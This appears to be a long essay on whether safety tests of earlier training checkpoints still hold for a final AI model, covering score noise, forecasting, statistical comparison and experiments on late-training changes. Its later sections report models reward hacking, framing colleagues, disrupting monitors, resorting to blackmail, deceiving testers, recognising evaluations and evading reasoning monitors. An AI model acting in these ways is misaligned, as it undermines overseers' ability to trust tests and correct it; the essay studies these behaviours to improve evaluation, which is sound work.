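A model's score rises and falls a little from one checkpoint to the next, even near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on 30 benchmarks for four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model. They used the last 30 checkpoints of each size, taken 1,000 training steps apart. The smallest model's scores on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points. That model has about a billion weights.

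At the largest size, 32 billion weights, the variation depended heavily on the test. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 1.2% of the average score for a broad general-knowledge test, 2.4% for school maths problems, 3.7% for short programming tasks and 8.9% for a set of 500 harder maths problems. If a model averaged 50% on the harder maths, a typical checkpoint would score four or five points above or below that, and two checkpoints would typically differ by about six. Some of this variation may be real improvement, because the 30 checkpoints span about 30,000 steps of training.

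This variation limits how strict a confirmation test can be. If scores normally differ by six points and the developer treats every three-point change as a warning, most warnings will be false alarms, and each one could lead to weeks of repeated testing. A developer can estimate the normal variation by running the test on several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that five checkpoints gave a rough estimate for almost all their benchmarks and that 20 gave a close one for most.

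All the benchmarks became more reliable as questions were added, up to about 1,000, but some improved little after that. Scores on one set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from a well-made science test. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 1,000 questions, so adding more should still help. On the 12 hardest hacking tasks that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, one more success raises the score by about eight percentage points.

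Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints worked better. When the researchers used small models to predict a larger model's average score on six maths tests, averaging the scores of the small models' last checkpoints cut the error from 11.3% to 2.3%. That gain was unusually large, and averaging reduced the error on only 20 of the 30 individual benchmarks. At almost every stage of training, averaging also made it possible to predict more accurately whether the better of two partly trained models would still be ahead at the end.

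Another improvement was to measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of only marking its answer right or wrong. This detects progress earlier, because the probability can rise steadily for a long time before the model starts to answer correctly. The change reduced prediction errors on 73% of the benchmarks. However, it requires a known correct answer, so it would be hard to use on a hacking exercise that a model could complete in many ways.

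Whether a single checkpoint is enough depends on the test and on the size of the difference that matters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) investigates whether briefly training models on artificial text before ordinary pretraining improves them. On a grammar test, the benefit was a few points, less than the variation between checkpoints of the same run, so the researchers averaged many checkpoints. On a range of practical tasks, the choice of checkpoints changed the average benefit by at most 0.3 points.

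### Forecasting later scores from earlier ones

Random variation would matter less if scores followed a predictable path. A developer could then test a checkpoint, forecast the final model's score and plan protections based on that forecast. Such forecasts have sometimes worked, mostly when training targets the skill being tested and the training method stays the same.

An early motive was to get warning of dangerous skills. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, because weaker models score no better than chance and stronger ones do well. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, mentions deception, biological risk and malicious software agents as areas where policymakers would want time to prepare. The researchers found that fine-tuning models on examples of a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that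 the amount of fine-tuning data affected how much weaker. They could use that pattern to estimate when a later model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

The same idea supports fine-tuning a checkpoint on dangerous material before testing it, which former OpenAI staff complained the company had largely neglected. A fine-tuned checkpoint's failure is much better evidence about the final model than an ordinary checkpoint's. But the method forecasts what more capable models will do, so a developer would need separate evidence that it also works for the last few weeks of one model's post-training.

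A checkpoint's score from the middle of pretraining can understate what the model has already learned. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints from a long training run with separate models that had completed training on the same amount of text. The checkpoints consistently did worse on both maths and general tasks, probably because developers normally make smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run, and the checkpoints had not reached that phase.

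A model can also gain a skill abruptly during training and later lose much of it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks the ability to continue a repeated pattern in Pythia, a family of small open models. The skill appeared abruptly after about 2.1 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). The smallest model later lost much of the skill, and its score on one measure fell from 0.93 to 0.36. An internal component that the skill depends on developed one public checkpoint before the skill appeared, which gave some warning of its appearance. To get such a warning, researchers need to know which component to watch, and that would be much harder for something as complicated as planning an attack.

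Forecasts are less reliable when they span the step from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises earlier research in which checkpoints that scored higher after fine-tuning sometimes became weaker final models after identical reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studies the problem in three model families, repeating the reinforcement learning at least four times for each set of training data. In one family, models that had received different fine-tuning finished with very similar scores. A developer comparing two fine-tuned checkpoints therefore can't assume that the lower-scoring one will remain less capable.

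Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, may predict the final model's scores better than a checkpoint's own scores do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 between this loss and scores after reinforcement learning, meaning that models with lower loss tended to score higher. The correlation grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. It was weaker for scores just before reinforcement learning began, so a test at that point can miss potential that later training brings out.

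Within a single run of reinforcement learning, forecasts can be very good. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to scores from the early part of a run:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. For a model with eight billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

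The shape of the curve is part of the reason. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between the two after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It would score about 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. The second half of the run would add only three points, so a test at 50,000 GPU-hours would predict the final score well.

This forecast assumes that the training method doesn't change. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a developer that made this correction halfway through a run would have to discard its forecast. Some methods that looked better early on ended up worse, and others became unstable as training continued. The main forecasts were for scores on 1,000 maths questions set aside from the training collection, which are easier to forecast than performance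 on a skill nobody is deliberately teaching.

Forecasts for other skills are less reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. An unchanged maths score is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge of viruses is unchanged.

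The number of attempts allowed per question also matters. On a difficult planning task, the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. More often, particularly in maths, the single-attempt success rate rose while the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts fell. Someone who can check each result automatically, as a hacker often can, may be able to make that many attempts, so a confirmation test that allows only one could miss a change in what they can achieve.

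Developers can also learn from models they have already trained. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent runs of post-training tend to improve a base model on the same questions. An existing post-trained version predicted a new run's improvements better than any signal from the base model itself. A developer could therefore build a confirmation test from the questions that improved in the last run, since those are the most likely to reveal a change in the next.

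Prediction could also make testing quicker. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes, small programs trained to estimate how well a model will do without running the full benchmark. On one coding benchmark, a probe trained on the checkpoint at step 200 scored 0.79 when applied to step 1,200, while one trained at step 1,200 scored 0.76, so the older probe had not become outdated in that case. This could reduce the computing needed for frequent checks, but the developer would still need to run the full benchmark for a launch decision.

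### How far scores can move during reinforcement learning

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an unusually detailed record of how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on examples first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The score rose unevenly, by an average of six points per 1,000 steps. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 71.0% for the end of the run.

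The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers to about 65,000 tokens. A forecast based on earlier steps would have missed the jump, because a change in settings caused it. Testers can make a similar mistake if they limit a checkpoint to short answers but customers can later let the final model think for longer.

R1-Zero is an extreme case, because it began reinforcement learning with no other post-training. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for general use, is closer to what happens after a developer tests a late checkpoint. DeepSeek trained a checkpoint called Dev3 for 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 steps included general instructions and rewards for answers that people would prefer.

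| Test | Dev3 checkpoint | Final DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| Answers preferred to another model's (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 62.1% | 87.6% |

A confirmation test of general-knowledge and maths questions would have shown almost no change. But over the same period, the model became clearly better at programming and much better at giving answers that people like. Such improvements might also affect the result of an uplift trial, but DeepSeek did not run one on the two versions.

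A confirmation test should therefore cover the skills that the remaining training is likely to change and those that the developer worries about most. The developer can predict these changes better than outsiders can because it knows what that training contains.

### How to compare two versions

Suppose an early checkpoint answers 40% of a 200-question test on dangerous biology correctly, and the final model answers 46% correctly. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 6-point difference has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −4 to +16 points.

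This interval includes zero, so the difference between the two versions is not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the versions are the same, because the interval also includes an improvement of 15 points, which could be very important. Smaller tests give wider intervals, so a developer that required only "no significant difference" would be most likely to pass with the least informative test.

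Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then treats the versions as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference. Drug regulators use similar reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine can replace the original.

With dangerous capabilities, the developer mainly needs to rule out a large increase. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the score rose by less than five points. In this example, the upper limit for the increase is about 14 points, so the final model fails. Even if both versions scored exactly 40%, the upper limit would be about eight points, and the model would still fail. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two versions are equally capable, the developer would need to test each on about 1,200 questions.

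Few tests of dangerous capabilities have that many good questions, but the developer can learn more from the ones it has by pairing the results. It gives both versions the same 200 questions and looks at those on which their results differ. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being easy for both versions and others being too hard for both.

Suppose the checkpoint correctly answers six questions that the final model gets wrong, the final model correctly answers 18 that the checkpoint gets wrong, and the two get the same result on the other 176. The difference is still six points, but the interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points. Because it excludes zero, the developer has good evidence of a real improvement, which the independent comparison did not detect.

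Pairing also makes it easier to show that two versions are similar. If each version correctly answers 12 questions that the other gets wrong, their scores are equal and the upper limit for the increase is about four points. This is within the five-point margin, but the limit for the same scores exceeded that margin when we treated the results as independent. Pairing helps most when the two versions get mostly the same questions right and wrong, as neighbouring checkpoints of one model usually do.

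Cheng and colleagues used a paired comparison to study how reinforcement learning changed a model's reasoning on 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies across 16 answers to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The interval for the change ran from −0.78 to −0.38, so the researchers could be confident about a modest change. Asking each question several times also reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers.

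Choosing the margin is harder than doing the arithmetic. It has to be larger than the normal variation between checkpoints, or harmless changes will keep failing the test, but smaller than any change that would alter the launch decision, or the test could miss that change. For some tests, no margin may meet both conditions, and the developer would then need a better test or have to repeat the slow ones.

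The right margin also depends on what the test stands in for. A developer that wants only the final model's score on an automated test can run the test again. It needs to compare the checkpoint's score with the final model's when it uses the automated test to show that an earlier uplift trial's result still holds, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The margin should then be the increase in the automated score that corresponds to a meaningful increase in what people can do, and somebody would have to measure that relationship first. A margin chosen after seeing the scores is not much use, because the developer can always choose one that the model passes.

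### Testing until a model passes

The statistics above assume that the developer compares two versions once. It may instead run the same tests on many checkpoints and use the results to decide how to train the next one. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The card included tests of whether the models would deceive people or work against their developers.

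nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic seemed to follow an unstated rule, which was to keep training until enough tests passed and then release that checkpoint. Under such a rule, the released model is bound to pass most of the tests, so passing says less about whether it is safe. A model might pass because it recognised the tests and hid its intentions. Or it might have learned to behave well only in cases like the ones Anthropic tested. It could also simply be the first checkpoint to get lucky.

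Luck alone can have a large effect on a checkpoint's score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of realistic situations and the developer tests it on 30 scenarios. The chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 35%.

Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks its training is equally likely to produce these faulty checkpoints or safe ones that always pass. If the model passes on a single attempt, the chance that it is faulty is about 4%. If it passes when the developer had up to ten attempts, the chance is 26%. The developer could publish the same result in both cases, a perfect score on 30 scenarios.

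Real checkpoints from one run share most of their faults, so they are not independent. The chance of passing by luck would then be between 4% and 35%. But if the developer trains the model on situations like the test scenarios, the chance of passing could be higher than 35% even though the model still misbehaves elsewhere.

A developer that fixes a fault has to run the test again to see whether the repair worked, but it is hard to tell a real repair from a lucky pass or a narrow patch. In the example, the developer could hold back a second set of 30 scenarios and run it once, on the chosen checkpoint. A faulty checkpoint would have about a 4% chance of passing the new set, and the chance of getting through both stages would fall to about 1.5%.

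nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to use tests like these on the final model, but acknowledged a practical problem. If the model fails the reserved test, the developer will probably try to fix it, and the test will then have influenced training. The developer could prepare several reserved sets, but good scenarios take time to write, and each failure would use one up.

The objection also applies to outside testing. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Opus 4, not the released version. A post on the forum LessWrong, *notes on claude 4 system card*, argues that fixing the problems an auditor found does not mean the system has passed an audit. If the auditor spent its limited time on obvious faults, it may have missed subtler ones, so the post expected a new audit of the release candidate. This is a good argument for saving some of the outside testers' time for the end, especially when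 the first round goes badly.

### How Anthropic's staff replied

Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment answered the criticism, speaking for themselves. One said that nostalgebraist had not described the process well, because the team mostly did not rely on a fixed set of tests. It used automated searches for inputs that would make the model behave badly, and people also probed the model by hand. Because such tests keep changing, a model cannot simply memorise the answers. These methods revealed that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative.

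The same co-author said that the team had not tried very hard to train away everything it found. When the model resorted to blackmail in one test scenario, the team made general efforts to improve its character but did not train it specifically against blackmail, because it did not understand the cause and considered such a narrow fix unacceptable. The test therefore remained more useful as evidence, but the team launched a model with a known fault.

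The co-author conceded that changing the tests does not remove the problem, because a developer could still keep training until its best methods found no bad behaviour, leaving only the faults those methods could not find. The co-author agreed that these methods would not catch every problem in future models that could hide their intentions, but was unsure whether the methods had missed anything important in Opus 4.

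The other co-author described a different stopping rule, which was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. The team kept track of which tests had influenced training and gave more weight to those that had not. But it did not deliberately hold any test back until the end, so the separation was incomplete. How well this worked depended on the team's judgement, and outsiders have no record to check it against.

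The same co-author's best argument was that if Opus 4 were skilled at deception, it would probably have slipped up at some point during its development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. The team had tested several earlier snapshots, as well as similar older models. A developer that tests only the finished model doesn't have these earlier results. Selection doesn't weaken this evidence, as long as the developer keeps every result and counts the early failures as well as the final pass.

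In this case, the history was not entirely reassuring, because Apollo had found so much deception in the early snapshot that it advised against deploying it. Testers could detect deception at the time, but that doesn't show whether later training removed the tendency or only its visible signs. The argument also weakens as models become more aware that they are being tested, since a later checkpoint may avoid mistakes that an earlier one made.

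Both co-authors agreed the assessment was not rigorous enough to prove the model safe. One called it an incomplete pilot, which the team started because it worried about missing easy warning signs. The other said the main case for launching Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. That case relies much less on the behaviour tests and more on the capability tests, where repeated testing has a different effect.

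### Why the highest danger score is different

Anthropic reported the highest dangerous-capability score of any Claude 3.7 Sonnet snapshot. Because scores vary by chance, selecting the highest makes the model look more dangerous than it is. For the same reason, a model looks safer than it is when its developer chooses the checkpoint that behaved best in tests.

Suppose a developer will add stronger protections if a model scores at least 50% on a 200-question test, and the model's true ability corresponds to a score of 45%. The model has about a 9% chance of reaching 50% on a single test. If the developer tests ten equally capable checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is about 60%. Repeated testing makes a false alarm much more likely, so the developer may spend time on unnecessary protections. It also makes the developer less likely to overlook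 a model whose true ability is above 50%.

The best way to combine checkpoint scores depends on what they are for. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints gives a better forecast of the final score, because high and low results partly cancel out. The highest score is a more cautious basis for deciding on protections, and it still reflects a skill that appeared at one checkpoint and seemed to fade by the next.

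This approach is cautious because it counts every snapshot. A developer with several release candidates could instead launch the one with the lowest danger score and publish only that result. Some of the model's apparent safety would then be luck. The same is true when a developer tests ten checkpoints for bad behaviour and reports only the one that passed.

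## Experiments on how late training changes a model's behaviour

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer may therefore know what the last weeks of training contain and still not know which behaviour tests to repeat. Researchers study such changes by testing a model before and after further training.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

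In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Their later work suggests this happens because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If further training changes those words, the model may continue as if it had never learned to refuse.

Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect in 2025, now known as emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models in matched control experiments did not.

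Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how easily this effect appears and disappears. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, for roughly 700 steps each time. Every 25 steps, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model scored the answers.

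The model gave many more harmful answers soon after training on risky advice began. Just 40 safe examples then removed most of them, and in one version of the experiment the model kept behaving well through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again.

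The same study shows how a confirmation test could miss such a change. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but the researchers saw no strong change in how it handled openly harmful requests. A developer that repeated only its refusal tests would probably have concluded that the model's behaviour had not changed.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the related concern that common remedies can hide the problem, so that the model misbehaves only when something in the conversation triggers it. A short test without the trigger would find nothing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict its scores afterwards. A developer might be able to use this to choose which questions to repeat.

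### Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning

Developers try to keep examples of bad advice out of their training data, but reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking (cheating for a high score) without them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own coding tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere, cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developer's aims.

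Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They told the models about three ways to cheat on programming tasks, asked them not to cheat in those ways, and then rewarded any answer that passed the tests. For comparison, they ran the same training with those ways to cheat blocked.

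All four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. It appeared mainly in two of the six tests. In one, the model could frame a human colleague, and in the other, it could disrupt a system that monitored it. The most affected model in this version of the experiment, an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, framed the colleague 27% of the time and disrupted the monitoring 7% of the time. Its average rate of misbehaviour across all six tests was 6.4%.

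In another version, models learned about the cheats from made-up documents instead of instructions. One run of a smaller Olmo model then framed the colleague 65% of the time. Its average across the six tests was only 12.8%, and almost 11 of those points came from that one test. A developer that compared only average scores could easily underestimate such a fault.

In comparison runs with the loopholes closed, the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so cheating cannot explain the whole increase. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, misbehaved less than its comparison models.

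The choice of checkpoint affects these results. For one run, Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint. For the others, they picked one from just after cheating had peaked, which is a good way to find misbehaviour but may not show how the model behaves at the end of the run. One 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat and later stopped, so tests at different checkpoints could have given opposite results.

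Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* that brief training can change a model's behaviour. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights for only 24 steps on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. In some runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end it cheated almost every time. Misbehaviour in unrelated situations rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

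In the part of the experiment where the researchers traced misbehaviour most closely, it stopped rising once cheating was nearly universal. Every attempt then earned about the same reward, so the training program had almost nothing left to strengthen. Results from a behaviour test run before the model learned to cheat would therefore have been badly out of date a few steps later, but results from a test run after cheating levelled off would have stayed accurate. I think a useful rule is for developers to track the rate of reward hacking throughout training and wait for it to settle before they start the slow behaviour tests.

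The wording of the training instructions also made a large difference. Jose and Stastny told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the technique in their models, so its effect may depend on the model or the training tasks. Either way, the number of extra training steps doesn't reliably predict how much behaviour will change.

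Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted this view when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own work. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A checkpoint's stated views therefore poorly predicted how further training would affect it.

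### Evaluation awareness at successive stages

A model that passes a behaviour test early in training because it behaves well may, by the end of training, pass because it detects that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this change in two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training.

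Researchers gave every checkpoint 1,000 questions from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. Another model then judged whether the answers showed awareness of being tested. In the table, clear signs of awareness are explicit mentions of being tested and deliberate changes of behaviour.

| Checkpoint | 7 billion weights: any sign | 7 billion weights: clear sign | 32 billion weights: any sign | 32 billion weights: clear sign |
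|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness rose almost sevenfold. But the judge rated nearly all the additional cases weak or ambiguous, and the number of clear cases fell from about 16 in 3,000 to four. This is weak evidence that later training made the model better at spotting tests. The last increase came when the model learned to reason at length, and writing out more reasoning gives a model more chances to make an ambiguous remark.

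The researchers also built a simple detector that used the models' internal activity to separate test questions from real conversations. It worked to some degree even on checkpoints from before post-training, then worked better after fine-tuning on examples and about equally well from then on. However, its score for a question was only weakly correlated with whether the model would mention being tested (below 0.19 for every model). A developer that counts only the mentions may therefore underestimate how often a model distinguishes tests from real use.

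High rates of evaluation awareness can make a behaviour test unusable. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A developer whose behaviour results come from an earlier checkpoint should compare evaluation awareness in that checkpoint and the later version before relying on matching scores.

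### Behaviour that survives later training

These results raise the question of whether developers can make good behaviour last by instilling it early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, points to evidence that models tend to return to habits they acquired in pretraining, the stage that uses most of the data and computing power. If so, good habits acquired in pretraining may be hard to remove with later training.

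*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested several starting points for safety training. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included examples of refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Some models received this material from the start, and others after 20% or 60% of pretraining. One group never received it and saw only harmless text. The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after ordinary instruction training, and after further fine-tuning on school maths problems.

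With ordinary text generation, the models whose safety training started after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest in the first two tests. After the maths training, starting at about 20% worked best. Safety training in pretraining can therefore still help after unrelated fine-tuning, but the best version at one stage is not always the best at the next. The models with the earliest start had seen the most safety material, but they did best only with a special method of generating text that discards likely harmful continuations.

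The models were tiny by current standards, and a single pass through some maths problems is much milder than a developer's post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment closer to normal practice. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, a second copy on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

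The documents had the expected effect on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved alike. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. The later reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

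The reinforcement learning generally improved behaviour in conversation, although it was not meant to. During training, scores rose on every conversational test except one about blackmail. An early result can therefore be too pessimistic if later training improves behaviour. OpenAI notes that it tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic obtained a more lasting benefit by first training models on documents about how they should behave. It then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, models trained on the documents misbehaved less when acting as agents than models that were only fine-tuned. But the fine-tuning was also meant to improve behaviour, so this experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through training for another purpose.

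The best evidence for lasting good behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations that rewarded honesty, openness to correction and similar traits to an otherwise normal training mixture at OpenAI. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. We would expect about half if the addition had made no difference.

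The researchers then took a model that had received this training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its medical answers ended up somewhat less bad than those of a comparison model, and its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

This experiment is both reassuring and worrying for a developer that tests early. Well-established habits may resist harmful training, but a small addition to the training mixture changed dozens of behaviour scores. Scores for deception and reward hacking improved even when the researchers limited the new conversations to health. A developer that added health data late in training might repeat its medical tests without realising that the others also need repeating.

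### Finding out what changed between two versions

Repeating old tests reveals only the changes those tests measure. Model diffing instead compares two versions of a model to look for differences that nobody specified in advance.

The simplest method compares their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the following steps:

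1. Give both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users.
2. Ask a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group as a claim, such as "version A gives more dangerous advice".
4. Check each claim on 500 new prompts.

The method found that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had begun to give dangerous or unethical advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but in those cases it always identified the right version. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. It found undocumented changes in style between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

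The method missed the main change in another model, which researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman, because the model never expressed this assumption in its answers to the prompts. Rare behaviour is hard to find for the same reason. If a new fault appears in one answer in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 prompts will not produce it. Kempf and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to established tests and do not consider it ready to be used alone as a safety audit.

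A second method can detect changes that don't show up in the model's answers. Before a language model produces each token, it gives every possible next token a score. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, feed ordinary web text to both versions and subtract one set of scores from the other. They list the tokens whose scores rose most at each point in the text, then find which tokens appear most often across these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give the word "cake" a higher score even in text about something else.

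In a test on a model with 52 hidden biases, a single pass of the method found words related to about a third of them. This is a useful start, since some teams of human auditors have failed at similar tasks after tens of hours of work. But the words it finds may not make clear what the model will do. In one experiment, a group of words in capital letters reflected only the headings in the training documents.

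Other methods compare the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which learns a common set of internal features for two models and picks out those that only one model has. The paper likens this to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Such comparisons have helped researchers understand emergent misalignment and models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, but Kocher and colleagues consider some of these methods too expensive to use widely.

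A model's behaviour can change even when its internal activity stays similar. In Olmo 3, the internal pattern that distinguished tests from conversations was almost identical at the last three stages, with a similarity of at least 0.998 out of 1. Yet between the last two stages, the share of the larger model's answers with some sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1%. Rao and colleagues also found that sudden changes in the weights, which earlier researchers had linked to emergent misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

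I don't think any of these methods could serve as a confirmation test by itself. They can show that something has changed, but when they find nothing, the developer learns little. If a confirmation test caught only a third of important changes, the developer in the worked example, where such a change has a 25% chance of occurring, would have about a 17% chance of launching on a wrong result. That figure is only illustrative, because hidden biases in an experimental model are not the same as important late changes. The methods would be more useful for deciding which slow tests to repeat. For instance, if a comparison found that the model's medical advice had become bolder, that would be a good reason to bring the medical experts back.

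Developers can also compare two versions of a model on tasks from real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch of GPT-6 Astra describes how the company simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) it had found in previous rounds of testing. The same checks would work on an early checkpoint and a final model.

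But OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A fall in warnings can therefore mean better behaviour, weaker detection or both. A developer could not tell which from the warnings alone, but OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation.

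### Which late changes matter most

New reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can pass by cheating is the late change most likely to overturn an early result about behaviour. It can alter how the model behaves in unrelated situations within a few dozen steps, and the developer may not know that a task has a loophole until the model finds it. Late training in reasoning is the next most likely, because it may change how often a model mentions that it is being tested and how much of its thinking a monitor can read. Narrow fine-tuning on flawed examples can do as much damage as cheating, but a developer can inspect the examples first. Continuing the same training after the rate of cheating has settled seems the least risky.

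Most of the experiments probably exaggerate the danger. The researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples or broken tasks, usually with little else mixed in, and often told the model how to cheat. Developers train on many kinds of task and normally include safety training. The two OpenAI experiments used more realistic training, and behaviour mostly improved in both. Golechha and colleagues could not produce consistently high misbehaviour even when they tried.

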